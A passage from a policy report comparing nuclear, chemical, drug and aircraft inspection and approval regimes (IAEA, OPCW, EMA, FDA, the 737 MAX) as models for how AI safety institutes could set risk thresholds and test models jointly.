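Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare the two kinds of limit. A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much. A capability threshold is a level of ability beyond which a system is deemed too risky. The three authors consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably.

A numerical risk limit applies directly to harm, which is what people fear. It takes account of safeguards and of how many people might misuse a model, and it lets a government ask why it should tolerate more risk from an AI company than from a chemical plant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A number also makes explicit the political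 choice of how much risk to accept, which Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make.

A precise limit is of little use when the estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A company that wanted to release a model could meet almost any limit by choosing optimistic assumptions about attackers. This problem is serious, and AI has no long record of disasters that could be used to correct the estimates. But whoever sets a capability threshold at 70% makes similar assumptions, usually without writing them down. An explicit estimate at least lets other institutes challenge them.

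Capability thresholds have the practical advantage that institutes can test for them now. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making risk thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. A test score comes much closer to this than an estimate of future attacks does. Nuclear inspectors similarly set their detection goals as quantities of material, which can be measured. An AI threshold would have to specify the test's settings, including the token budget.

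A capability threshold can have the same fault as the Delaney clause, because it applies equally to a model that ten vetted laboratories use and one that anyone can download. Developers mostly avoid this by using the threshold to trigger safeguards rather than a ban, but someone then has to decide how often those safeguards may fail.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. This would suit a joint test between governments that accept different levels of risk. In the biological example, suppose one government allows a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year and its partner allows 1 in a million. They agree on the model's score, the number of attackers and the results of 3,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, all of which failed. The more tolerant government can approve the model, but its partner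 would need to see another 27,000 attempts fail.

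## How nuclear and chemical inspectors check one site together

The public demands that no country secretly turn peaceful nuclear material into a bomb, which is about as absolute as demanding that AI be safe. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks this through inspections and bookkeeping. It calls these checks "safeguards", a word that in AI refers to measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. But in the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA says that "it is not possible to provide absolute assurance" and that it aims for credible assurance instead.

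### From a country's declaration to a vote

The process starts with the country's own accounts. Under a comprehensive agreement, the country describes the design of each nuclear plant and reports every change in its stock of nuclear material. Within 30 days of each stocktaking, it also sends a comparison of what should be in the plant with what is there. Countries that have accepted an additional protocol declare more, including uranium mines and research. This helps the IAEA look for undeclared material.

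Inspectors then visit. They compare the plant's records with the country's reports, check seals and cameras, and count and measure a random sample of the containers. The IAEA calculates the size of the sample as

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where *N* is the number of containers, *D* is the number a country would have to empty to get enough material for concern, and *β* is the chance the IAEA will accept of missing all the emptied ones. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the amount of concern is 8 kg. A country would have to empty four containers. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one of them, inspectors must measure 88 containers, while for a 20% chance they need only 11. These were the IAEA's "high" and "low" detection levels in the IAEA's 2001 edition of the glossary.

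The country could instead take 40 grams from every container. Every container in the sample would then be short, but only a precise instrument could detect a 2% loss. Inspectors therefore divide the sample between quick checks for empty containers and slower measurements that can find small losses.

An inspector's measurement rarely matches the plant operator's exactly. The IAEA divides the difference by the operator's value and tests whether measurement error could explain the result. If error can't explain it, the agency investigates, because the operator may have falsified the records.

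Back in Vienna, a group of IAEA staff combines the inspection results with satellite images, trade data and information from other governments, and internal committees review the group's findings. The IAEA usually sends the country a preliminary statement within 60 days of each inspection. An unresolved problem can become an "anomaly". Possible anomalies include refusing access and any failure to meet an inspection objective, "regardless of the reason". Under a rule like this, the configuration fault that kept UK AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards would have counted as an open problem, no matter who caused it.

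Once a year the IAEA reports its conclusions to its 35-country Board of Governors. The wording depends on how much the inspectors were entitled to see. The strongest conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, requires both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspections only of particular items, so the IAEA's conclusion about them for 2024 covered only those items, Nuclear Engineering International reported. If the evidence points to a violation, the Board votes on whether the country has broken its agreement and whether to report it to the UN Security Council.

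### How "no diversion" becomes a detection goal

"Diversion" means taking declared material out of peaceful use for a weapon or for an unknown purpose. The IAEA can't show that nobody has taken a single gram, so it looks for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for material wasted in manufacturing. The IAEA also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts, and sets a deadline for inspectors to notice a loss.

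| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not used in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in the uranium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

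The detection goals come from the 2001 glossary, and the IAEA could already relax them for countries where it had found no sign of undeclared material. Since 2014 it has designed a separate approach for each country. The quantities are the same for every country, but the amount of inspection varies.

The 2001 glossary says that detection times should roughly match the time needed to make the parts, but in the first row they don't. A country that had plutonium metal and had prepared everything else could finish the parts about three weeks before the goal required inspectors to notice. Monthly visits are presumably a compromise between how quickly the parts can be made and what inspectors and plants can manage.

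Measurement error also limits what the IAEA can promise. If a plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium between stocktakings, with an uncertainty of 1%, inspectors cannot tell a loss of 8 kg from ordinary error using the accounts alone, so they also need seals and cameras. Lowering the alarm level would catch smaller losses but cause more false alarms, so the IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of at most 5%. Institutes that set a threshold for an AI model face the same trade-off, but they rarely state both how often they expect false alarms and how often they expect to miss a real problem.

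### Splitting samples among laboratories

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths, because handling uranium or plutonium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. According to the IAEA, this method can detect less than a trillionth of a gram. The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria shares the analysis with 24 partner laboratories in 11 countries. It first screens each cloth and replaces its details with a code, so that the partner laboratories don't know which country the cloth came from. *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*, by Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski, records that inspectors collected about 2,000 of these samples at more than 100 sites in the programme's first five years, from 1996.

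Separate laboratories often do two kinds of analysis in parallel: examining individual particles, and dissolving the whole sample to measure its average composition. The results can differ and both be correct. If a cloth holds a lot of natural uranium and a few specks of highly enriched uranium, the average may not look suspicious even though some of the particles do. Two AI institutes can likewise report different but correct results if one gives an average score and the other gives the single worst answer.

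Other differences do come from mistakes, and the IAEA prepares for these before it has any results to argue about:

- Before entering a site, the team can wipe its own hands and clothes, which later shows whether it brought contamination with it.
- Inspectors take several wipes from the same place, so analysts have more than one to compare.
- The IAEA hides quality-control samples among the real ones, which shows whether a laboratory is measuring accurately.

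With this evidence, the agency has a good chance of finding which result is wrong. A majority vote among laboratories would not reliably identify the error, since two of them could share a fault. If a sound result conflicts with the country's declaration about the site, the IAEA raises the discrepancy with the country.

### How the chemical weapons organisation qualifies its laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague also relies on national laboratories and publishes the requirements for qualifying. A "designated" laboratory needs an accredited quality system. It must also have taken at least three of the last five official proficiency tests and passed its last three in a row (OPCW, 2023). Two A grades and one B across those three tests are enough (OPCW, 2022). The OPCW runs separate programmes for environmental samples and for biomedical ones,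 such as blood, so a laboratory can qualify for one without the other (OPCW, 2025).

In a proficiency test, the laboratory must identify which relevant chemicals, if any, a sample contains, from a practically endless list of possibilities. One outside laboratory helps prepare the samples and another helps judge the answers. A laboratory that fails may lose its designation or have it suspended, and in either case the OPCW stops sending it real samples, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. In March 2026, 29 laboratories in 24 countries were designated for environmental samples (OPCW, 2026).

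In a real case, inspectors can analyse some samples on site and send others to The Hague. Staff there give the samples new codes and send them to two designated laboratories in different places. A conference presentation by Atas shows this sequence. Each laboratory receives three unlabelled containers: the real sample, a control and a blank. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, describes earlier proficiency tests that were easier because the laboratory knew which container was the blank. LLNL ran its own exercise with unlabelled containers to see how it would report under more realistic conditions.

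The control and the blank help when the two laboratories disagree. If one laboratory finds a nerve agent in its blank, its own handling is probably at fault. If both blanks are clean and only one laboratory finds the agent in the real sample, the two results alone don't show which laboratory is right, and someone has to recheck the data or test spare material.

### Two inspectorates at one plant

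Euratom, the EU's nuclear community, and the IAEA both inspect nuclear plants in the European Union. Euratom already had its own inspectors when the IAEA began checking most of Euratom's members in the 1970s. At first, IAEA staff observed Euratom's work, or the two worked as a joint team. According to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, this took more effort than they wanted and led to unnecessary duplication. Plants that make reactor fuel accounted for 60% of the inspection work.

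In 1992 the two agencies agreed on the New Partnership Approach, under which they would use the same equipment and methods, schedule visits together and share data. Under a principle called "one job, one person", an inspector from one agency does a task and both agencies use the result, with quality checks that let each draw its own conclusion. The approach was meant to let the IAEA spend less and use fewer inspectors while keeping its ability to verify independently.

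How independent the IAEA's checks must be depends on why a second inspectorate is there. If the worry is honest mistakes, the IAEA can repeat a few of Euratom's measurements and trust the rest. But Euratom belongs to the countries it inspects, and some outsiders may fear that it would protect one of them. To address that fear, the IAEA must be able to take any measurement itself, including ones Euratom didn't expect it to repeat. Shared equipment is a weakness in both cases, because one miscalibrated or altered instrument would mislead both agencies.

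Argentina and Brazil, which both had secretive nuclear programmes in the 1980s, created a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991. Through it they inspect each other, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Under an agreement in force since March 1994, the IAEA also inspects, and the two agencies are meant to avoid needless duplication while each reaches its own conclusions. They coordinate visits and share some equipment, much as the IAEA does with Euratom.

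A country has good reason to inspect its neighbour carefully if that neighbour might become a rival. The two countries could also be lenient with each other, which is one argument for having the IAEA there too. In AI, the equivalent would be UK AISI leading the tests of American models and CAISI leading the tests of British ones. This would partly address the concern about CAISI's duty to promote American industry, but most of the leading models are American, so Britain would do most of the inspecting and gain little protection.

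### Iraq, 2002–2003

On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council voted 15–0 for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final chance to disarm. IAEA inspectors returned later that month under this stronger mandate. Other UN inspectors, led by Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons.

One argument concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. On 5 February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. He admitted that experts disagreed, but argued that the tubes were made far more precisely than rockets would need. The IAEA examined Iraq's rocket programme and found records showing that engineers had tightened the specifications after earlier failures. On 7 March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that the tubes were probably for rockets, and that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived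 nuclear weapons programme.

Both sides were looking at the same tubes but explained their precision differently. The disagreement did not simply follow nationality, since specialists in the US Department of Energy also doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges. Another dispute was much easier to resolve. Washington gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, and within weeks the agency established that they were forgeries, which it could not have done without the documents themselves.

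The Council was also divided over what to do. France, Germany and Russia wanted to give the inspectors more time, and Blix estimated that the remaining work would take months. The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution, then dropped it on 17 March without a vote, and the invasion began three days later. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. This settled the factual question in the IAEA's favour, but too late to affect the decision. Even with more measurements of the tubes, governments could still have disagreed about how much uncertainty justified a war.

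### Iran since June 2025

The dispute over Iran began with traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its agreement. Nineteen countries voted for the resolution, eleven abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. According to UN Geneva (2025), inspectors had been unable to determine whether the programme was "exclusively peaceful", which is a weaker claim than saying Iran was building a bomb.

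Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing its nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The Board has voted three more times:

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran must comply fully and give information about its uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
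| 10 June 2026 | Iran must declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | The IAEA must report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

After the November vote, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) covers the vote the following June. The Board's membership changes every year, so the rising vote totals don't necessarily mean that any country changed its position.

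The Board treated the finding and its consequence as separate decisions. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that reporting Iran for the breach required a new resolution, which came 15 months after the finding. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, but the text of the resolution (IAEA, 2025) is from June 2025.) The report to the Security Council was the first of its kind in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) points out that sanctions are unlikely to follow because Russia and China can veto them.

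The most important fact the inspectors can't establish is the location of 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has said it could be enough for ten bombs, though this doesn't mean that Iran has one. A larger majority, or even a unanimous vote, would not establish where the material is.

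Iran and Western governments also disagree about whether inspectors could safely visit the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said in September that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that, according to Grossi, no technical reason prevented access. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. This disagreement is about facts, and a supervised visit to one bombed site could resolve much of it. But the bombing can't explain every gap in inspections. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let the agency inspect.

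Najafi argues that holding Iran responsible blames the victim of an attack for its effects, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by PressTV, an Iranian state outlet. Iran, Russia and China also say that the September referral had no legal basis and politicised a technical matter. The four Western governments reply that Iran's obligations are not optional. Fighting resumed in February 2026 and damaged more nuclear sites, and in October Grossi asked a Security Council meeting for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran had not granted it by 19 November.

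### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. Altman raised the idea again at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and said such a body should be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances. The IAEA seems a poor model for speed, since 15 months passed between its Board's finding on Iran and the Board's report to the Security Council.

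At the same summit, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. This objection would apply to an AI agency of any design. Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, had argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in June 2023 that the IAEA model might not be the best one for AI.

There are good reasons to doubt that these inspection methods would work for AI. The IAEA's bookkeeping depends on the fact that if someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the store is 8 kg short. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find. A developer can also change a model overnight, while plutonium in a sealed container stays almost the same for years. AI testers who work harder can get a higher score from the same model, whereas a laboratory that works harder may find fainter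 traces of uranium but doesn't change the amount in the container. AI also has no equivalent of the significant quantity, a threshold based on well-understood physics.

The chips that train and run large models are easier to count. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares them to the materials for nuclear weapons and recommends that governments track the chips. Counting chips could show who can train a large model, but institutes would still have to test the model to learn what it can do.

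The laboratories' methods are easier to copy than the treaty. Institutes could remove a model's name before sending its answers to graders, which the Network did not do for the Japanese graders in its second exercise. They could hide answers with known grades among the others, to check both human graders and judge models. They could take a proficiency test, in which every institute receives a model with an ability that only the organisers know about. An institute that failed to find the ability would have reason to improve its elicitation, and its partners would have reason to give less weight to the next low score it reported.

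Institutes could run a test together, as the IAEA and Euratom share inspections, and still write separate conclusions. Those conclusions would be worth little unless each institute had the right to rerun any part of the test without warning the other. Like the IAEA, the institutes could also limit their conclusions to what they had access to. Another institute can check a claim such as "We found no dangerous cyber ability in the version we received, with its filters off and 50 million tokens per attempt." If the developer had refused access or supplied a faulty version, the institute should conclude that it could not tell.

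## How drug and aircraft regulators review one product

Nuclear and chemical inspectors report what they find and leave governments to act on it. Drug and aircraft regulators also decide whether a company may sell its product, so when two of them disagree, a medicine can be on sale in one country but not in another. Several groups of regulators now review products together, but the groups differ in how much of the final decision their members share.

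### The European procedure for a new medicine

A company can get one licence to sell a new medicine throughout the European Economic Area. It applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The committee has one member from each EU country, one each from Iceland and Norway, and up to five additional specialists. Most of the evidence comes from studies that the company paid for, and the committee doesn't run its own trials.

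Two members of EMA's committee, called the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, lead the review of each new medicine. They come from different countries, and each forms a team, mainly from their own national agency. The teams assess the evidence independently and write separate reports, and at least one other committee member checks the reasoning in both. This costs much less than 27 national reviews and still gives the committee two independent opinions. Two AI institutes could likewise assess the same set of logs independently and write separate reports.

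EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* allows up to 210 days for the review, not counting the time the company spends answering questions:

1. By day 120, the committee merges the two reports and sends the company a list of questions. The clock stops, usually for three months, while the company prepares its answers.
2. By day 180, the two teams have assessed the answers. The committee usually sends a second list, and the clock stops for about another month.
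3. By day 210, the committee votes. Before voting, it can question the company in person and consult outside doctors, scientists and patients.

The committee can't recommend a medicine while a major objection remains unresolved. It reaches a consensus about 90% of the time. Otherwise the majority decides, and EMA publishes the dissenters' names and reasons. EU law bars governments from giving members instructions that conflict with their committee work, though members still rely on their national agencies for staff.

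A company has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. A new rapporteur and co-rapporteur then look at the points the company raised, using only data that existed at the time of the first opinion. The same committee votes again, so the check is less independent than an appeal to a separate body.

The committee's opinion is formally only advice. The European Commission makes the binding decision after consulting the member states. EMA's *Leqembi recommended for treatment of early Alzheimer’s disease* explains that each country then decides what to pay for the medicine. A government that doubts the medicine's value can therefore decline to fund it, but can't ban it.

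### When one country objects to another's approval

Many medicines, including most generics, reach the European market by a different route. One country assesses the medicine, and the other countries where the company wants to sell it are expected to accept the assessment. A country can refuse only if it sees a "potential serious risk to public health", and it must give detailed reasons. Under the Commission's guideline, the objecting country has to show a significant probability that a serious hazard, such as death or lasting disability, will affect public health.

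The countries first have 60 days to settle the disagreement among themselves. If they fail, it goes to EMA's committee for an opinion, and the Commission then issues a decision that binds all of them, including the objector. Under EMA's *Timetable* (2023), a case that began on 26 April could reach an opinion by 20 July, including a pause for the company's answers. Countries that accepted the original assessment can license the medicine in the meantime.

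The narrow ground for objecting makes it harder for a government to protect its own industry by blocking a foreign product. It also means a country can lose a dispute simply because it accepts less risk than its neighbours. EU members agreed to this by treaty. The Network's members have made no such agreement, so an institute that objected to a partner's verdict on an AI model would have nobody to refer the dispute to.

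### Shared reviews, separate decisions

Regulators in other fields share much of the review work, but each country still makes its own decision. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started Project Orbis, in which several countries review the same cancer drug. That September, the United States, Australia and Canada approved a combination of two drugs for a form of womb cancer on the same day. Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland had already formed the Access Consortium in 2007, and the UK joined it at the start of 2021.

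| | Project Orbis | Access Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities | FDA, with Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK | Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK |
| Products | Cancer drugs | New medicines of all kinds, and some generics |
| How they divide the work | Each reviews the application, and the FDA coordinates | Each can assess a different part, which the others check |
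| What they share | Review documents, questions and discussions | Assessments and a joint list of questions |
| What each authority keeps | Its own decision, conditions and product label | The same |

In the fullest form of Orbis, the company applies to all participating countries within about a month, so their reviewers can discuss the drug while they are still forming their views. In the most limited form, the FDA sends its partners a finished review, which saves them effort but shows them the American conclusion before they reach their own.

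In the Access Consortium, one country might assess how a company makes a drug, another the animal studies and a third the clinical trials. This saves more work than Orbis does, but if one country misses a problem in its part, the others may not look closely enough to find it. AI institutes face the same trade-off when each tests for a different risk. Access and Orbis would both suit the Network better than the European procedure in one respect, because neither requires a government to accept another's decision.

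### How often American and European regulators agree

Officials from the FDA and EMA compared their agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA at first declined eight drugs that EMA approved, while EMA at first declined one that the FDA approved. Both agencies eventually approved all nine. According to Paquet, the agencies agreed on 91% of first decisions and on 98% after companies reapplied or appealed. The two remaining disagreements were over a fertility drug and a muscular dystrophy drug, which only EMA approved. The EU ended the muscular dystrophy drug's licence in 2025 because later studies had not confirmed that it worked.

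The agencies most often reached different decisions because they drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked. The second most common reason was that they had different data. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so EMA sometimes saw longer follow-up or extra trials. Differences in procedure also made the agencies' first decisions seem to differ more than they did. EMA pauses its review to wait for missing data, while the FDA can decline the application and let the company resubmit. When the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, it usually did so with data that EMA had received during its first review.

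An agreement rate of 91% also means less if regulators approve most applications. Two agencies that each approved 95% of applications at random would agree on about 90% of them. AI institutes that passed nearly every model would also often agree by chance. It is better to compare only the cases in which at least one regulator had serious doubts, but these are rare. *New drug submissions in Canada* found only five cases in which the Canadian regulator and the EMA had considered the same information, and the outcomes differed in two of them.

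Counting approvals can make regulators seem to disagree much more often than they do. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) reports 185 new drugs that only the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, and 42 that only EMA approved. But a missing approval often means nobody applied. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals between the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) covers 814 American approvals of drugs for rare diseases. By the end of 2023, the EU had not authorised 271 of these uses, but EMA had refused only nine. Ding and colleagues conclude that companies never applied in most of the other cases, perhaps because they expected too little profit. Similarly, if only one institute has published a warning about an AI model, the others may not have tested it.

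Regulators disagree much more often about who should get a drug. Cramer, Sørup and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancies in the therapeutic indications granted by the European Medicines Agency*, studied 36 new cancer drugs that both the EMA and the FDA had approved. For 15 of them (42%), the approved uses differed notably, for example in which treatments a patient had to try first. Seguier, Moya and colleagues, in *EMA vs FDA Approvals of Innovative Medicines*, a 2026 conference abstract by consultants, compared 300 uses that both agencies had approved. The EMA's version was narrower in 59% and the FDA's in 24%, and the two were equivalent in only 17%. Seguier and colleagues probably counted smaller differences than Cramer and colleagues did. In a study of 263 drugs that Al-Faruque (2025) reported on, American, European and Swiss regulators all tended to approve drugs for broader groups of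 patients than the trials had covered. The Americans did so most, which is consistent with the EMA's version being narrower more often than the FDA's.

Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the data. Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026), in *FDA first to global follow-on*, followed 36 cancer drugs that received fast-track approval first in the United States. The EMA later approved 28 of them, often for a broader group of patients or with later data, typically from about four and a half months further into the trial. Japan approved 15, nearly all by its standard route and with separate analyses of Japanese patients. But Cramer and colleagues found that differences in the maturity of the data were about equally common whether or not the approved uses differed. They think the agencies' policies are a more likely explanation. This is a reasonable inference, not a direct finding,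 because they reached it by ruling out other causes in a small sample.

### Lecanemab

Regulators can disagree even when they have largely the same evidence, as they did over lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody that clears the protein amyloid from the brain. Its main trial followed 1,795 people for 18 months and measured their decline on an 18-point scale. Scores worsened by 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 points with a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points, or about 27%.

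Lecanemab can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Most patients with this side effect have no symptoms, but a few have died. The risk is highest for people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant.

| Authority | Decision | Who could receive lecanemab |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Full approval, July 2023 | Patients with any number of copies of ApoE4, with a prominent warning |
| EMA's committee | Negative opinion, July 2024 | Nobody |
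| UK medicines regulator | Approval, August 2024 | Patients with no copies or one |
| Australian regulator | Refusal, October 2024 | Nobody |
| EMA's committee, after re-examination | Positive opinion, November 2024 | Patients with no copies or one |

Japan, China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Israel had also approved the drug by the time EMA's committee first rejected it, according to Citeline's *EU Blow For Alzheimer’s Drug Leqembi; Eisai To Appeal*. BioSpace reported that FDA staff had also raised the problem of brain swelling and bleeding, and that a panel of outside advisers found the balance of risk and benefit acceptable. Australia reversed its refusal in 2025 and approved the drug for the same narrower group of patients as the UK and the EU.

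EMA's committee refused the drug because it considered the benefit too small to outweigh the risk. Eisai, the company applying, then proposed to leave out patients with two copies of ApoE4 and reanalysed the trial without the 274 participants who had them. EMA (2024) gives the results:

| | All participants | Participants with no copies or one |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,795 | 1,521 |
| Worsening with lecanemab | 1.21 points | 1.22 points |
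| Worsening with a placebo | 1.66 points | 1.75 points |
| Brain swelling with lecanemab | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Small brain bleeds with lecanemab | 16.9% | 12.9% |

Restricting the drug to this group reduced the rate of swelling by about 30% and left the benefit roughly the same. The risk was still substantial. Lecanemab caused about one extra case of swelling for every 13 people treated in this group, compared with a rate of only 1.3% among those on a placebo. The committee also required brain scans before treatment and before the 5th, 7th and 14th doses, a system to keep the drug from patients outside this group, and a register of everyone in the EU who takes it.

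Even with these conditions, 16 members, close to half of the committee, signed a dissent. EMA's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024) shows that they included three of the four members who had led the two reviews, among them Peter Mol, the rapporteur for the re-examination. Most of the members who had studied the application most closely were therefore outvoted. The majority may still have been right, but the lead reviewers could not control the outcome.

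Part of the dispute was about evidence. The dissenters doubted that clearing amyloid had been shown to slow the disease, and wanted stronger results from a drug with only one main trial. They also pointed out that nobody knew the long-term effects of repeated small bleeds, and that ordinary clinics might miss warning signs that trial doctors would catch. Another trial or several years of follow-up could answer much of this. But the dissenters thought the register would be hard to interpret because it would cover only people who took the drug.

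The rest of the dispute was about how to weigh a small benefit against a small chance of death. Both sides had the same figures for the narrower group. The dissenters thought a difference of about half a point was too small to justify the risk, while the majority thought it was worthwhile with the safety measures in place. Measuring the difference more precisely would not have settled this. Alzheimer Europe (2024), a patient organisation, had argued that patients should be able to weigh the risks themselves with their doctors. But EMA's advisory group, which included patient representatives, had concluded that the effects were too small to matter clinically.

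The weighing probably mattered more, because the benefit figures hardly changed between the two opinions. The committee's earlier decisions also suggest that it is stricter than the FDA in this field. BioCentury's *Leqembi marks fifth disagreement between FDA and CHMP on neurology medicines* (2024) counted the refusal as the fifth in several years for a drug against brain degeneration that the FDA had approved. In 2025 the committee turned down donanemab, a similar Alzheimer's drug, then recommended it four months later for a narrower group of patients.

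The Commission asked the committee to consider newer safety information, and in February 2025 the committee replied that its November opinion could stand. EU governments could not reach a sufficient majority for or against the drug, and the Commission licensed it in April 2025, 27 months after Eisai applied. Regulators continued to monitor the drug, and EMA's *Scientific conclusions and grounds for the variation to the terms* (2026) records a change to the licence in February 2026, after a periodic review of safety reports.

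### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators normally rely on one another more than drug regulators do. The authority in the manufacturer's country certifies a new design, and other countries check selected parts of that work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX and delegated many of the checks to Boeing employees.

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and the EU did so on 12 March. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but grounded it the next day after new evidence linked the two crashes. The regulators initially disagreed partly because China and the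 EU were willing to act on the possibility of a common cause, while the FAA waited for evidence of one.

In April 2019 the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The team had experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired it. The team reported that October and made 12 recommendations.

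The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's certification documents described MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control function, in fragments, so nobody had assessed it as a complete system. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without updating all the safety documents. FAA staff knew too little about the system to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The team also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees carrying out checks for the FAA.

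These findings came from one authority's records, which foreign regulators can rarely read. AI institutes can't read the US framework for testing models while its text remains secret. The finding about MCAS is relevant to AI testing because a developer can likewise strengthen a model after testers have seen an early checkpoint.

The review team had no say in when the aircraft could fly again. Each authority decided that for itself:

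| Authority | When it allowed flights | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 November 2020 | New software that compares two sensors, changes to wiring, and simulator training for pilots |
| Brazil | 25 November 2020 | Essentially the American conditions |
| Canada | 20 January 2021 | The American changes, plus a procedure for pilots to switch off a false stall warning |
| European Union | 27 January 2021 | The American changes, a similar stall-warning procedure, and a temporary ban on using the autopilot for some precision landings |
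| China | Directive on 2 December 2021, with passenger flights from January 2023 | Changes to the aircraft and pilot training |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decided in spring 2019 to require its own approval of Boeing's changes and to carry out a broader review of the design. It also made its own test flights. American, Brazilian, Canadian and European officials evaluated the new pilot training together, so they shared part of the testing but kept their decisions separate.

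EASA took ten weeks longer than the FAA and required the same physical changes to the aircraft, but its extra work led to different instructions for pilots and an agreement from Boeing to develop a further safeguard against false sensor readings. It also allowed European officials to tell passengers that they had not simply trusted the FAA again. China's much longer delay is harder to explain by safety concerns alone, because its relations with the United States were poor at the time and it was developing a competing aircraft.

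### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

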